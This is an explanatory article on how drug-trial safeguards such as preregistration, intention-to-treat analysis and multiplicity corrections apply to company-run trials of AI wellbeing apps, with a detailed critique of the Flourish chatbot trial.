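# Company-run trials of AI wellbeing apps and companion chatbots: which drug-trial safeguards carry over

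## How drug trials came to be guarded against their sponsors

Companies that sell conversational AI for better mood or companionship have begun to test it in randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to a product or a comparison. The products fall into two overlapping groups. A wellbeing app is a consumer app that promises better mood, connection or coping but does not claim to treat an illness. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use for company or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. In many of these trials, the company that sells the product is also the sponsor, the organisation that initiates the study and takes responsibility for it, and its employees are among the authors.

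Drug companies have run trials of their own products for decades. Lawsuits and regulators have opened enough of their files to show in some detail how commercial interests influence published results. In response, medical journals, legislators and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have added safeguards over time. Each safeguard addresses a particular failure, so it is hard to judge whether it suits a chatbot trial without knowing what that failure was.

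### Random assignment, effect sizes and p-values

Suppose that 1,000 people hear about a wellbeing app. Half of them are working hard at feeling better and would gain 6 points on a 100-point mood scale over the next month without the app. The other half would gain 2. The app adds 1 point for anyone who uses it. If 400 people from the motivated half and 100 from the other half choose to download it, users gain 6.2 points on average and non-users gain 2.8. A company that compared the two groups would announce a benefit of 3.4 points, more than three times the true benefit.

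If a coin toss decides who gets the app, each group of 500 contains about 250 motivated people. The app group gains 5 points and the other group gains 4, so the difference is the one point that the app adds. The coin toss balances motivation between the groups even if researchers never measure it or think of it. The balance holds only if researchers compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the app, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. A company that drops the people who never opened the app reintroduces self-selection.

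A gain of 1 point is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary. The standardised effect size, written d or g, is the difference between groups divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation). With a spread of 5 points, the app's effect size is 0.2, which is small by convention (0.5 is medium). The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the product did nothing. With 500 people in each group, a gap of 1 point has a p-value of about 0.002. With 50 in each group, the same gap has a p-value of about 0.32, well above the customary threshold of 0.05 for "statistical significance". A very small p-value therefore doesn't show that an effect is large, and a small trial can miss a real effect.

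The threshold is also meant for a single test. Someone who measures twenty unrelated outcomes for a useless product has a 64% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05. This problem is called multiplicity, and the usual remedy is to name one measure in advance, the primary outcome, and judge the trial's success or failure by it.

### Study 329

In April 1994 SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. Investigators at 12 North American psychiatry centres randomised 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or placebo. All the tablets came inside capsules of the same colour so that neither patients nor doctors would know who was taking which. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*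 in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective.

Fourteen years later, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the company's data according to the company's own protocol and reached the opposite conclusion. The protocol's two primary outcomes were the change in score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, and the share of patients whose score halved or fell to 8 or below. It also defined a worthwhile benefit in advance as a difference of 4 points on the scale. The planners expected a standard deviation of 10, which made the target effect size 0.40. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, a gap of 1.6 points between paroxetine and placebo. The p-value across the three groups was 0.20. On the other primary outcome, 67% of the paroxetine group and 55% of the placebo group responded, with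 a p-value of 0.27.

The reanalysts found no significant discrepancies in the primary efficacy data, so the company had not falsified the scores. But Keller and colleagues reported four measures as significant that appear in neither the protocol nor its amendments. The company's internal report attributes them to an analysis plan drawn up about two months before anyone broke the blinding. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never received it. The protocol had also called for a test of all three groups together, with paired comparisons to follow only if that test was significant. The internal report and the paper present the paired comparisons without the three-group test. The internal report covered 28 variables. If 28 measures were independent of one another, a useless drug would produce a significant result on at least one of them about three times in four. Measures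 of depression overlap, which lowers the figure, but the 2001 paper included no correction for multiple comparisons.

The way adverse events were coded obscured the harms. An adverse event is any harm or worsening during a trial, whether or not the product caused it. The company's dictionary classed suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". Keller and colleagues counted such events in five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo, and the internal report in seven and one. The reanalysts, who included the weeks in which patients tapered off the drug, counted them in eleven and two. The paper also merged psychiatric events with headache and dizziness into a "nervous system" category, which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, the figures are 61 and 15. The paper also left out every adverse event that affected fewer than 5% of patients.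 The total number of adverse events on paroxetine was 265 in the paper, 338 in the internal report and 481 in the reanalysis.

The reanalysts had interests too. Le Noury and colleagues declared that David Healy had served as an expert witness against GSK, and that a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse company documents in a class action over this trial. They also conceded that other reasonable coders would reach somewhat different counts of suicidal events. GSK maintained that the 2001 article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors. Neither the efficacy finding nor the direction of the harms depends on which side one trusts. The efficacy finding follows from applying the protocol to undisputed numbers, and the company's own internal count of harms was already higher than the published one.

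Correction came slowly and mostly from outside the journal. New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, and in 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a medical communications company produced the paper's drafts with limited input from the named authors, who have denied ghostwriting. The journal attached its first warning, an expression of concern, on 30 September 2025. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction, ruling that the plaintiff lacked standing. The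 journal's own review was still open then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

### Trials that never reached print

Study 329 was at least published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) traced what happened to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its later-stage trials, good and bad, so Turner and colleagues started from the agency's reviews and looked for the matching journal articles.

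Of the 74 trials, the FDA had judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The effect size in the published articles was 32% larger than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or editors had rejected them.

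In a follow-up under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were published accurately, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones. That is 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the follow-up's count, which differs slightly from the original's. Six negative trials were never published. The other two appeared only in a single pooled paper, which reached a significant result by handling dropouts differently from the planned method. Inflation of the effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and the two newest drugs showed no sign of bias. The improvement followed the introduction of registration rules, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it without them. The old pattern may persist. In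 *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026), Kennedy claims that a leading psychiatry journal published as positive a trial that the agency had judged negative, though this is one physician's reading of the FDA documents.

### How much the sponsor matters

Antidepressants could be an unusually bad case. Andreas Lundh and colleagues looked at drugs and devices more widely in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results more often, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones do. Sponsored studies also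 reached favourable conclusions more often (risk ratio 1.34), and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Only four papers covered harms, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers generated the random sequence, concealed it or followed patients up, and the sponsored studies were better blinded. The standard checklists for bias could not account for the gap in results. A company's trial may therefore meet every item on such a checklist and still produce a biased result.

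In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different funding, to rule out the possibility that sponsored drugs do better only because companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials Wyeth paid for, but in only one of the three with other funders. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved, an increase of roughly half over the base of 0.35. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker funded the trial or employed one of the authors, so the estimate covers developer-involved trials in general.

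Differences in dose, duration or type of patient explained little of this, but adding unpublished trials to the data explained most of it. The effect was also smaller after journals began to require registration, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, although Oostrom notes that other norms were changing in the same years. Most of the distortion in psychiatric drug trials arose after the data were collected, when somebody decided what to make public. For chatbots, this is the most useful finding in the drug literature, because it suggests looking first at which results are made public.

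*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% of those without. Highly cited trials are mostly successes, which explains why both rates are high but less easily explains the gap between them. Results favoured the sponsor about as often whether or not a trial's full protocol was available.

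### The safeguards and how well people obey them

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Force in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before the first participant enrols | Disappointing trials vanish | Journal rule since 2005; law since 2007 for most trials of FDA-regulated products |
| Posting of results | Registered trials stay silent | Law for the same trials |
| Named primary outcome | Authors pick the outcome after seeing the data | Part of the legal registry entry; journal custom otherwise |
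| Control group and blinding | Time, attention and hope pass for a product's effect | FDA standard for drug approval; journal custom otherwise |
| Data monitoring board | The sponsor alone watches the results come in | Mostly custom |
| Adverse event reporting | Harms disappear in coding or summary | Law towards the FDA and the registry; journal custom in the article |
| Financial disclosure | Readers cannot see who gains | Law towards the FDA and for payments to clinicians; journal custom in the article |

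Journal editors acted before legislators did. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if its sponsor had entered it in a public registry at or before the start of enrolment. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting after 1 July 2005, and sponsors had until 13 September that year to register trials already under way. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) repeated the condition in May 2005. Registrations rose by 73% in five months. Preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analysis, made before anyone sees the data, and a registry entry is its minimal form. But the editors can enforce their rule only by refusing papers, and Turner and colleagues report that many journals that profess the policy still publish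 trials that sponsors registered late or not at all.

Congress made trial registration a legal duty in section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, and a later regulation, 42 CFR Part 11, spells out the requirements (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*). The law also requires those responsible for a trial to post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal registry, generally within a year of completion. It covers trials that test an FDA-regulated product and have a link to the United States, but exempts the earliest safety studies of drugs and feasibility studies of devices.

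Compliance is mediocre. The FDA's own analysis (2026) found no results on the registry for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded, and it announced the letters on 13 April (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026). It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day (RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). It has never done so, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, which counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices. By 2022 the agency could have collected more than $5 billion in penalties.

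Registration has another weakness even when sponsors comply, because somebody has to compare the entry on a government website with the article published elsewhere. The FDA's reviewers do make a comparison, since they receive the protocol before the trial starts, but journal readers mostly do not. As a remedy, Turner and colleagues favour the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before the study begins. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, but few of the major medical journals did.

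Control groups and blinding guard against a different kind of error, which arises because people get better with time and attention, and from expecting to. The placebo group in Study 329 improved by 9.1 points, and without that group the 10.7-point improvement on paroxetine would have looked like a large drug effect. Blinding keeps participants, staff or analysts from knowing who received what, so that their expectations don't favour one group. US rules for drug approval call for adequate and well-controlled studies, and the Cochrane figures on blinding show that sponsors take this requirement seriously. It is harder to meet with software, because a tablet can be hidden in a capsule but people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. App researchers choose among a waitlist control, which gets nothing until the trial is over, an active control, which does something else of similar time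 and appeal, and a sham control, which gets an imitation of the product without the ingredient that supposedly works.

A data monitoring board is a small panel of clinicians and statisticians, independent of the sponsor, who examine the results by group while a trial is running and can advise the sponsor to stop it. The board protects participants if one group is being harmed more than another. It also keeps the sponsor from seeing interim results and ending the trial when they happen to look favourable. US regulations require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent. For other research, FDA guidance recommends boards for large trials and for those where death or serious injury is a real possibility, and the National Institutes of Health requires them for many of the trials it funds. In Study 329, the company held the randomisation list. The researchers looked at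 189 patients midway, without breaking the blinding, found less variation in scores than expected, and cut the recruitment target. A board is meant to notice problems such as an imbalance in suicidal events while patients are still taking the drug.

A sponsor testing an unapproved drug must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and within 7 days if it was fatal or life-threatening. Sponsors must also report every serious adverse event to the registry, but other events only if they affect more than 5% of participants in at least one group, which is close to the threshold that Keller and colleagues used. Authors and editors decide what goes into the journal article. Le Noury and colleagues cite an examination of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs in which 94 of 151 deaths and 8 of 15 suicides appeared in the trial summaries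 but not in the journal articles.

Financial disclosure takes three forms. Under 21 CFR Part 54, a company that applies to market a drug or device must tell the FDA about investigators' financial stakes, such as pay that depends on the outcome, patents, or shares in a listed sponsor worth more than $50,000. For investigators the sponsor employs, it need only disclose that employment. The public can search Open Payments, a federal database in which makers of drugs and devices covered by public insurance must report what they pay to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals. Journal authors fill in the ICMJE's disclosure form, and editors decide what to do about it. TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for trial transparency, relayed the Cochrane reviewers' complaint that journals often fail to enforce disclosure of a sponsor's role in designing, conducting and publishing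 a study.

Disclosure is also the weakest of the safeguards because it doesn't change the trial itself. Readers must decide for themselves how much to discount the result. Oostrom's figure of 0.17 standard deviations is one of the few available to guide them, and it comes from double-blind drug trials.

### Products that need no trial

Nearly all of the legal duties above apply only to products that the FDA regulates as drugs or medical devices, and most wellbeing apps and companion chatbots are neither. The apps typically combine exercises, mood tracking and conversation with an AI coach. The chatbots include products built for companionship, such as Replika, and general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people talk to about their troubles whether or not the maker intended it. A company that promises better mood or companionship, without claiming to treat a disorder, can usually sell its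 product without having tested it on anyone.

A company that runs a trial anyway does so by choice. Federal law does not require it to register the trial, post the results, report harm to the FDA by a deadline, or declare investigators' shareholdings to the agency. University partners may require review by an ethics board, and public funders may set their own conditions. The journal editors' 2005 registration rule applies most widely, because the ICMJE counts studies of behavioural interventions as clinical trials, provided the outcome concerns health. It binds a company only if the company wants to publish in a journal that enforces it. A company can release results directly on a preprint server, in an investor presentation or on an app-store page without meeting any of these rules.

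## The Flourish trial: what preregistration did and did not settle

Flourish Science, a company in Palo Alto, California, launched a wellbeing app called Flourish in 2024 and tested it on students that autumn. The company voluntarily adopted several safeguards that drug companies accepted under pressure: random assignment, preregistration, an intention-to-treat analysis, public data and a statement of who stood to gain. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that students with the app did better than students without it on several measures of wellbeing. The differences are small, and whether they are statistically significant depends on how one corrects for the number of outcomes tested.

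### Six weeks on three campuses

The app's main feature is Sunnie, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini during the trial. Sunnie typically starts a session by asking about the user's mood, then talks with the user and suggests an activity, such as journaling, a breathing exercise, a walk or a compliment to a friend. Users earn badges for completing activities, and a weekly summary shows how their moods have changed. The company wants to strengthen good moods, resilience and social ties before problems develop, so Cachia and colleagues treat wellbeing as the main outcome and symptoms of depression or anxiety as additional outcomes.

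The team enrolled 486 undergraduates: 245 at Chapman University, 175 at the University of Washington and 66 at Foothill College, a community college in California. About four in five were women. The team recruited them through psychology courses or Chapman's pool of research volunteers, and they earned credit for each survey they completed. Software randomly assigned each student to a group at the end of the first survey, so researchers could not steer promising students towards the app. Students in the app group received a download code and were asked to use Flourish at least two days a week. The rest formed a waitlist control group and continued with whatever support their college already offered. Comparison with a waitlist can show whether having the app is better than not having it, but not which part of the experience is responsible.

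All students were due to answer surveys at weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6. All four surveys measured positive affect (how well adjectives such as "relaxed" and "cheerful" described the student), negative affect and loneliness. Only the first and last measured belonging, closeness to the university, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing (a broad scale of purpose and good relationships). The team also measured depression, anxiety, stress and academic self-efficacy (students' confidence in their ability to study).

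Only 65.8% of the students answered all four surveys, and 15.4% answered just one. At week 6 the response rates were 74% in the app group and 70% on the waitlist. Cachia and colleagues kept every student in the group the software had assigned and fitted mixed-effects models, which draw a line through each group's scores over time, allow each student and each campus its own starting level, and test whether the two lines diverge. These models can use the remaining scores of a student who skipped a survey, but a student who answered only the first provides no information about change. The analysis therefore relies on the assumption that the missing scores would have followed the pattern of similar students who stayed. The similar dropout rates are reassuring but don't rule out bias, because the app group may have lost students who disliked the app while the waitlist lost students who were busy.

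How much the students used the app is less certain. The team could have collected exact figures from the company's servers but decided against it, citing privacy and the need for approval from several ethics boards. Instead, students copied numbers from the app's activity log into the surveys. By that count, 43% met the requested minimum of two days a week throughout, and 72% used the app at least once in every two-week period. These percentages probably describe only the students who answered the surveys, since 96% reportedly used the app in the first two weeks, but only about 81% of the group completed the week 2 survey.

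Cachia and colleagues also report average use of 3.49 days a week, which they take as a sign of the app's appeal, but their averages for the three two-week periods (5.85, 4.58 and 5.46 days) work out to about 2.65 days a week. The standard deviation of 3.46 days is also odd. Since a week has seven days, a spread that wide would require about half the students to open the app every day and nearly all the others never to open it. Perhaps some students typed in running totals. With these inconsistencies, the trial doesn't support firm conclusions about how much benefit a given amount of use produces.

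### Small gains in wellbeing, none in symptoms

The table below gives the average scores for the eight main outcomes. The relative change is the app group's change minus the waitlist's, divided by the spread of scores at week 0. Cachia and colleagues report the p-values in both their text and a table, and the two often differ.

| Outcome (range of scale) | App group, week 0 → 6 | Waitlist, week 0 → 6 | Relative change (standard deviations) | p, text | p, table |
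|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect (0–36) | 18.93 → 19.38 | 18.48 → 17.21 | +0.26 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Negative affect (0–36) | 12.84 → 12.29 | 13.35 → 12.85 | −0.01 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.58 → 5.10 | 5.60 → 5.40 | −0.17 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Belonging (0–10) | 5.64 → 6.11 | 5.61 → 5.68 | +0.19 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Closeness to university (1–7) | 3.25 → 3.52 | 3.24 → 3.31 | +0.14 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
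| Resilience (6–30) | 18.67 → 19.31 | 19.04 → 18.73 | +0.21 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | 15.23 → 14.99 | 15.41 → 13.67 | +0.25 | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | 44.59 → 44.92 | 44.97 → 44.34 | +0.15 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Six of the eight p-values differ between the text and the table, as do some of the coefficients. The team may have run the models twice on slightly different versions of the data and updated only one set of numbers. None of the differences moves a result across the 0.05 threshold, but the p-value for resilience is 0.036 in one and 0.047 in the other, so small changes can matter for results this close to the threshold.

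The abstract claims more than either version supports. It lists closeness to the community among the significant improvements, although both p-values for closeness are above 0.05. Many people have probably read only the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025).

The largest effect Cachia and colleagues report is for positive affect at week 6, when the app group scored 2.17 points higher than the waitlist (d = 0.33, p = 0.002). About a fifth of that gap already existed at week 0, before anyone had downloaded the app. Comparing how much each group changed from week 0 to week 6 gives an effect of 1.72 points, or 0.26 standard deviations. The mixed model, which uses all four surveys, implies about 1.3 points, or 0.20 standard deviations. All three estimates are defensible, and all are small or slightly above small, but 0.33 on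 its own overstates the app's effect.

Most of the difference between the groups came from declines on the waitlist. The waitlist group's positive affect fell by 1.27 points during the term, while the app group's rose by 0.45. Mindfulness also fell clearly on the waitlist and hardly changed among app users. Cachia and colleagues call this "buffering", meaning that the app protected students against a decline. Midterm exams and deadlines make this explanation plausible. Belonging, however, rose in the app group and stayed almost flat on the waitlist.

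The trial found no detectable effect on negative affect. The margin of error is roughly 0.17 standard deviations, so the trial rules out a large effect but not a very small one. Depression, anxiety, stress and academic self-efficacy showed no significant effect either, with p-values of 0.462 or higher. Cachia and colleagues attribute these results to a healthy sample, light use and an app that doesn't target symptoms. That explanation is reasonable, since students who are not depressed have few symptoms to reduce, but it also means that the trial gives no grounds for recommending Flourish to someone who is depressed or anxious.

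For further support, the team asked the app group about their experience of using Flourish. Two coders found that 58% of the replies described better wellbeing and 22% credited the chatbot. Cachia and colleagues concede that, without an active control, some of the measured benefit may come from feeling supported or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. The comments can't remove that doubt, because a student who wants to please the researchers will do so as readily in an open reply as on a rating scale.

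### What an AsPredicted record can and cannot do

The team preregistered its hypotheses on AsPredicted, a free website where researchers fill in a short form about their hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and planned analysis. The site dates the form and keeps it unchanged, which is a real safeguard. With such a form, anyone could have checked within minutes whether GSK wrote its analysis plan for Study 329 before the unblinding.

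An entry on a trial registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov is public from the start, so outsiders can see that a trial exists and ask what became of it. AsPredicted is not a trial registry, and its forms stay private until their authors release them. A company could preregister five trials there, publish the one that worked and leave no public trace of the other four. AsPredicted also has no place for results and does not require anyone to report them. Readers can use a released form to check whether a published paper changed its outcomes, but they have no way to detect trials that disappeared entirely, which were the main distortion in the antidepressant literature. An AsPredicted form would also not satisfy the medical editors' registration rule of 2005, and Cachia and colleagues cite no registry entry for this trial.

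Even for a published trial, the protection depends on what the researchers wrote in the preregistration form. If they listed twelve outcomes without ranking them, they could still lead with whichever came out best. Cachia and colleagues link to their record but do not give its date. They name no primary outcome, and they do not say whether they had planned a correction for multiple tests or had listed depression, anxiety and stress alongside the wellbeing scales. The linked record would not open, so these points remain unchecked and the calculations below rely on the paper alone.

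### Six significant results out of twelve

The eight main outcomes and the four extras make twelve. If the app did nothing and the twelve outcomes were independent, each would have a 5% chance of a false positive at the 0.05 threshold, and the chance of at least one would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Twelve is a conservative count because it leaves out the subscales of affect and the separate comparisons at weeks 4 and 6.

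The simplest way to account for testing several outcomes is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the eight main outcomes, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 8, or 0.00625. The smallest p-value is 0.020, so none of the eight is statistically significant after the correction.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict for a study of this kind. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. An analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, equal to its rank divided by the number of tests and multiplied by the tolerated rate. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that falls within its limit and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as findings.

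| Rank | Outcome | p | Limit for 8 outcomes at 5% | Limit for 12 outcomes at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive affect | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 2 | Flourishing | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 3 | Belonging | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 4 | Resilience | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 5 | Mindfulness | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 6 | Loneliness | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| 7 | Closeness to university | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.058 |

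With a false discovery rate of 5% over the eight main outcomes, nothing passes, although the p-value for loneliness misses its threshold by less than 0.003. At 10% over all twelve outcomes, loneliness passes, and so do the five outcomes with smaller p-values. A statistician could defend either choice, but the app has six statistically significant benefits under one and none under the other. A preregistration should therefore name the correction as well as the outcomes, so that the choice is made before anyone sees the data. Cachia and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons when they tested for differences between kinds of student, and found no differences. They report no correction for the main outcomes.

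The difference in positive affect at week 6 (p = 0.002) would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests. But that comparison doesn't account for the gap between the groups at week 0, and it is one of several the team made at separate surveys. Cachia and colleagues say they expected the groups to diverge over time, and the p-value for that effect is 0.020.

Defenders of the trial can reasonably reply that the Bonferroni correction treats the outcomes as unrelated, when they are plainly related. A student who feels cheerful will probably also report less loneliness and more resilience. Seven of the eight main outcomes moved clearly in the app's favour, and the eighth hardly moved. If the app had no effect and the outcomes were independent, six or more of the twelve would have p-values below 0.05 in about one in 90,000 trials.

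The same overlap weakens that last figure, though. If random assignment happened to put a few more students with a good term ahead of them into the app group, cheerfulness, belonging and resilience would rise together, and a single chance imbalance would look like six separate effects. If the six scales all measured the same thing, they would amount to one finding with a p-value of about 0.03. The right figure lies somewhere between that and one in 90,000. The flat result for negative affect counts somewhat against a chance imbalance, because students having a good term should also have felt less sad. It fits equally well with an app that improves positive feelings and with students rating the positive items higher because they knew they had received a wellbeing app.

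The trial makes it likely that students with the app reported slightly better wellbeing than students without it, but it gives much weaker support for any one benefit, such as reduced loneliness. The team could easily have avoided most of the problem by running three tests instead of eight. Its own analysis of the opening survey sorted the outcomes into emotional, social and overall wellbeing, and it could have tested one combined score for each.

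In May 2025, Savela-Gomez, Kraft and colleagues, including Cachia and Zhao, presented a student poster, *Flourish and Student Loneliness*, using data from the same 486 students at Chapman. The abstract states one main hypothesis, that the app reduces loneliness, and reports support for it (p = 0.038). The authors also expected a larger effect in women but did not find one. The abstract does not mention that the trial measured eleven other outcomes, so the loneliness result looks as if it came from a trial designed mainly to test that outcome.

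### Several sites, one company

Running the trial on three campuses gave it twice as many students as Chapman alone would have supplied. Foothill's students were older, with an average age of 24 compared with just under 20 at the universities, and a larger share came from abroad. A result from three campuses is also less likely to reflect one popular lecturer or one college's unusually good counselling service.

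The three campuses count as one trial because the same team wrote the protocol, supplied the app and pooled the data. The statistical model includes a separate average level of wellbeing for each campus but only one effect of the app for all three. Cachia and colleagues do not report results by campus in the paper itself, and the samples were hardly large enough for that. Foothill had about 33 students in each group, enough to reliably detect only effects of around 0.7 standard deviations or larger, more than twice the largest effect the trial found. All the participants were students who had signed up for research in return for credit and were reminded of the app with every survey. People who find Flourish in an app store may stop using it sooner.

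Using several sites can also reduce a company's control over its trial data, and here it partly did. Cachia and colleagues disclose that Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao are "employees of, and serve on the board of directors for, Flourish Science Inc." Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School "serves as an advisor to the company and holds shares in Flourish". The other three authors, one at each campus, "led recruitment and data collection at the three sites" and declare no conflicts. Nobody received payment specifically for the study or the manuscript.

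This disclosure is fuller than many drug trials offered in the 1990s, but it has gaps. It mentions shares only for De Freitas, although the company's publicity names Zhao as chief executive and co-founder, and founders usually own part of their company. It also leaves out who analysed the data. Cachia and De Freitas are the corresponding authors, and the data and code are in a public repository that belongs to De Freitas's laboratory, which suggests that people with a stake in the company did the analysis or at least oversaw it.

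If so, the independent researchers worked at the stage where bias is least likely. Survey software assigned the students and recorded their answers, so a recruiter had little opportunity to favour the app. Research on drug trials links bias to later decisions about which results to emphasise and which to leave out. A company with only one independent researcher would do better to have that person run the analysis. The next best option is to publish the data and code so that anyone who doubts the results can rerun the models. A rerun would also show which set of p-values is correct.

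### How the trial compares with others

The Flourish trial is fairly careful by the standards of its field. In *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025) scored 176 trials of apps for depression and anxiety, conducted between 2011 and 2023, on 20 indicators of quality to see whether the trials had improved. The odds that a trial was preregistered rose by 27% with each year of publication, or about elevenfold over a decade. The odds that a trial reported adverse events rose by 32% a year. The only other significant change was a decline in how often apps were described as compatible with ordinary iPhones or Android phones.

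If nothing had really changed, about one of the review's twenty indicators should still fall below 0.05 by chance. A Bonferroni correction for twenty tests lowers the threshold to 0.0025. The review's confidence intervals imply p-values of about 0.001 for both preregistration and adverse events, so those two improvements remain significant, but the change in compatibility, at about 0.02, does not. The Flourish results would need to be about as strong as those two improvements to remain significant after the same correction.

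Despite the progress, fewer than 35% of the 176 trials reported adverse events and fewer than 20% were replications. Social Care Today's *Better studies of mental health apps needed* (2025) lists passive control groups, high dropout and short follow-up among the problems with early app trials, and all three apply to Flourish. Like most of the 176 trials, the Flourish trial didn't report adverse events. Cachia and colleagues describe a system that scans conversations for signs of crisis, shows the user a helpline and flags the exchange for a human reviewer, but they don't report how often it did so during the trial or whether any student got worse. The company had arranged to collect the information needed for a harms table, so the paper could easily have included a count of flagged conversations.

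Other reviews suggest that the preregistration and the intention-to-treat analysis put Flourish ahead of many competitors. In *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, 67% of 169 trials reported an intention-to-treat analysis and 47% had a low risk of bias from dropout. In *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, only 10% of the trials of self-guided apps had a low overall risk of bias. Trials were often rated worse because they lacked a preregistered analysis or because they relied on reports from participants who knew which group they were in. Flourish shares the second weakness. *An assessment of the informativeness of clinical trials in digital mental health* found that 152 recent trials met on average about half of 17 criteria for a useful trial and did worse on open research practices than on methods.

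One earlier, smaller trial of Flourish had results in the same direction. In *An AI-Powered Positive Psychology App for Student Well-Being*, Holland, Lin and colleagues (2025), again including Cachia and Zhao, tested the app for two weeks at a community college in northern California. Positive affect improved relative to the control group (p = 0.039), as did a measure of emotional challenges (p = 0.040). But the researchers randomised eight classrooms, with 40 students using the app and 19 not, and their reported statistics treat each student as independent. Classmates share a teacher and a timetable, so eight classrooms provide much less information than 59 unrelated students would, and the p-values are probably too small. The figures also imply that the analysis included only 41 students. The journal considering the paper stopped doing so in January 2026. Cachia and colleagues submitted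 the larger trial to a preprint server in November 2025, and the preprint page lists no journal publication.

### The registered follow-ups

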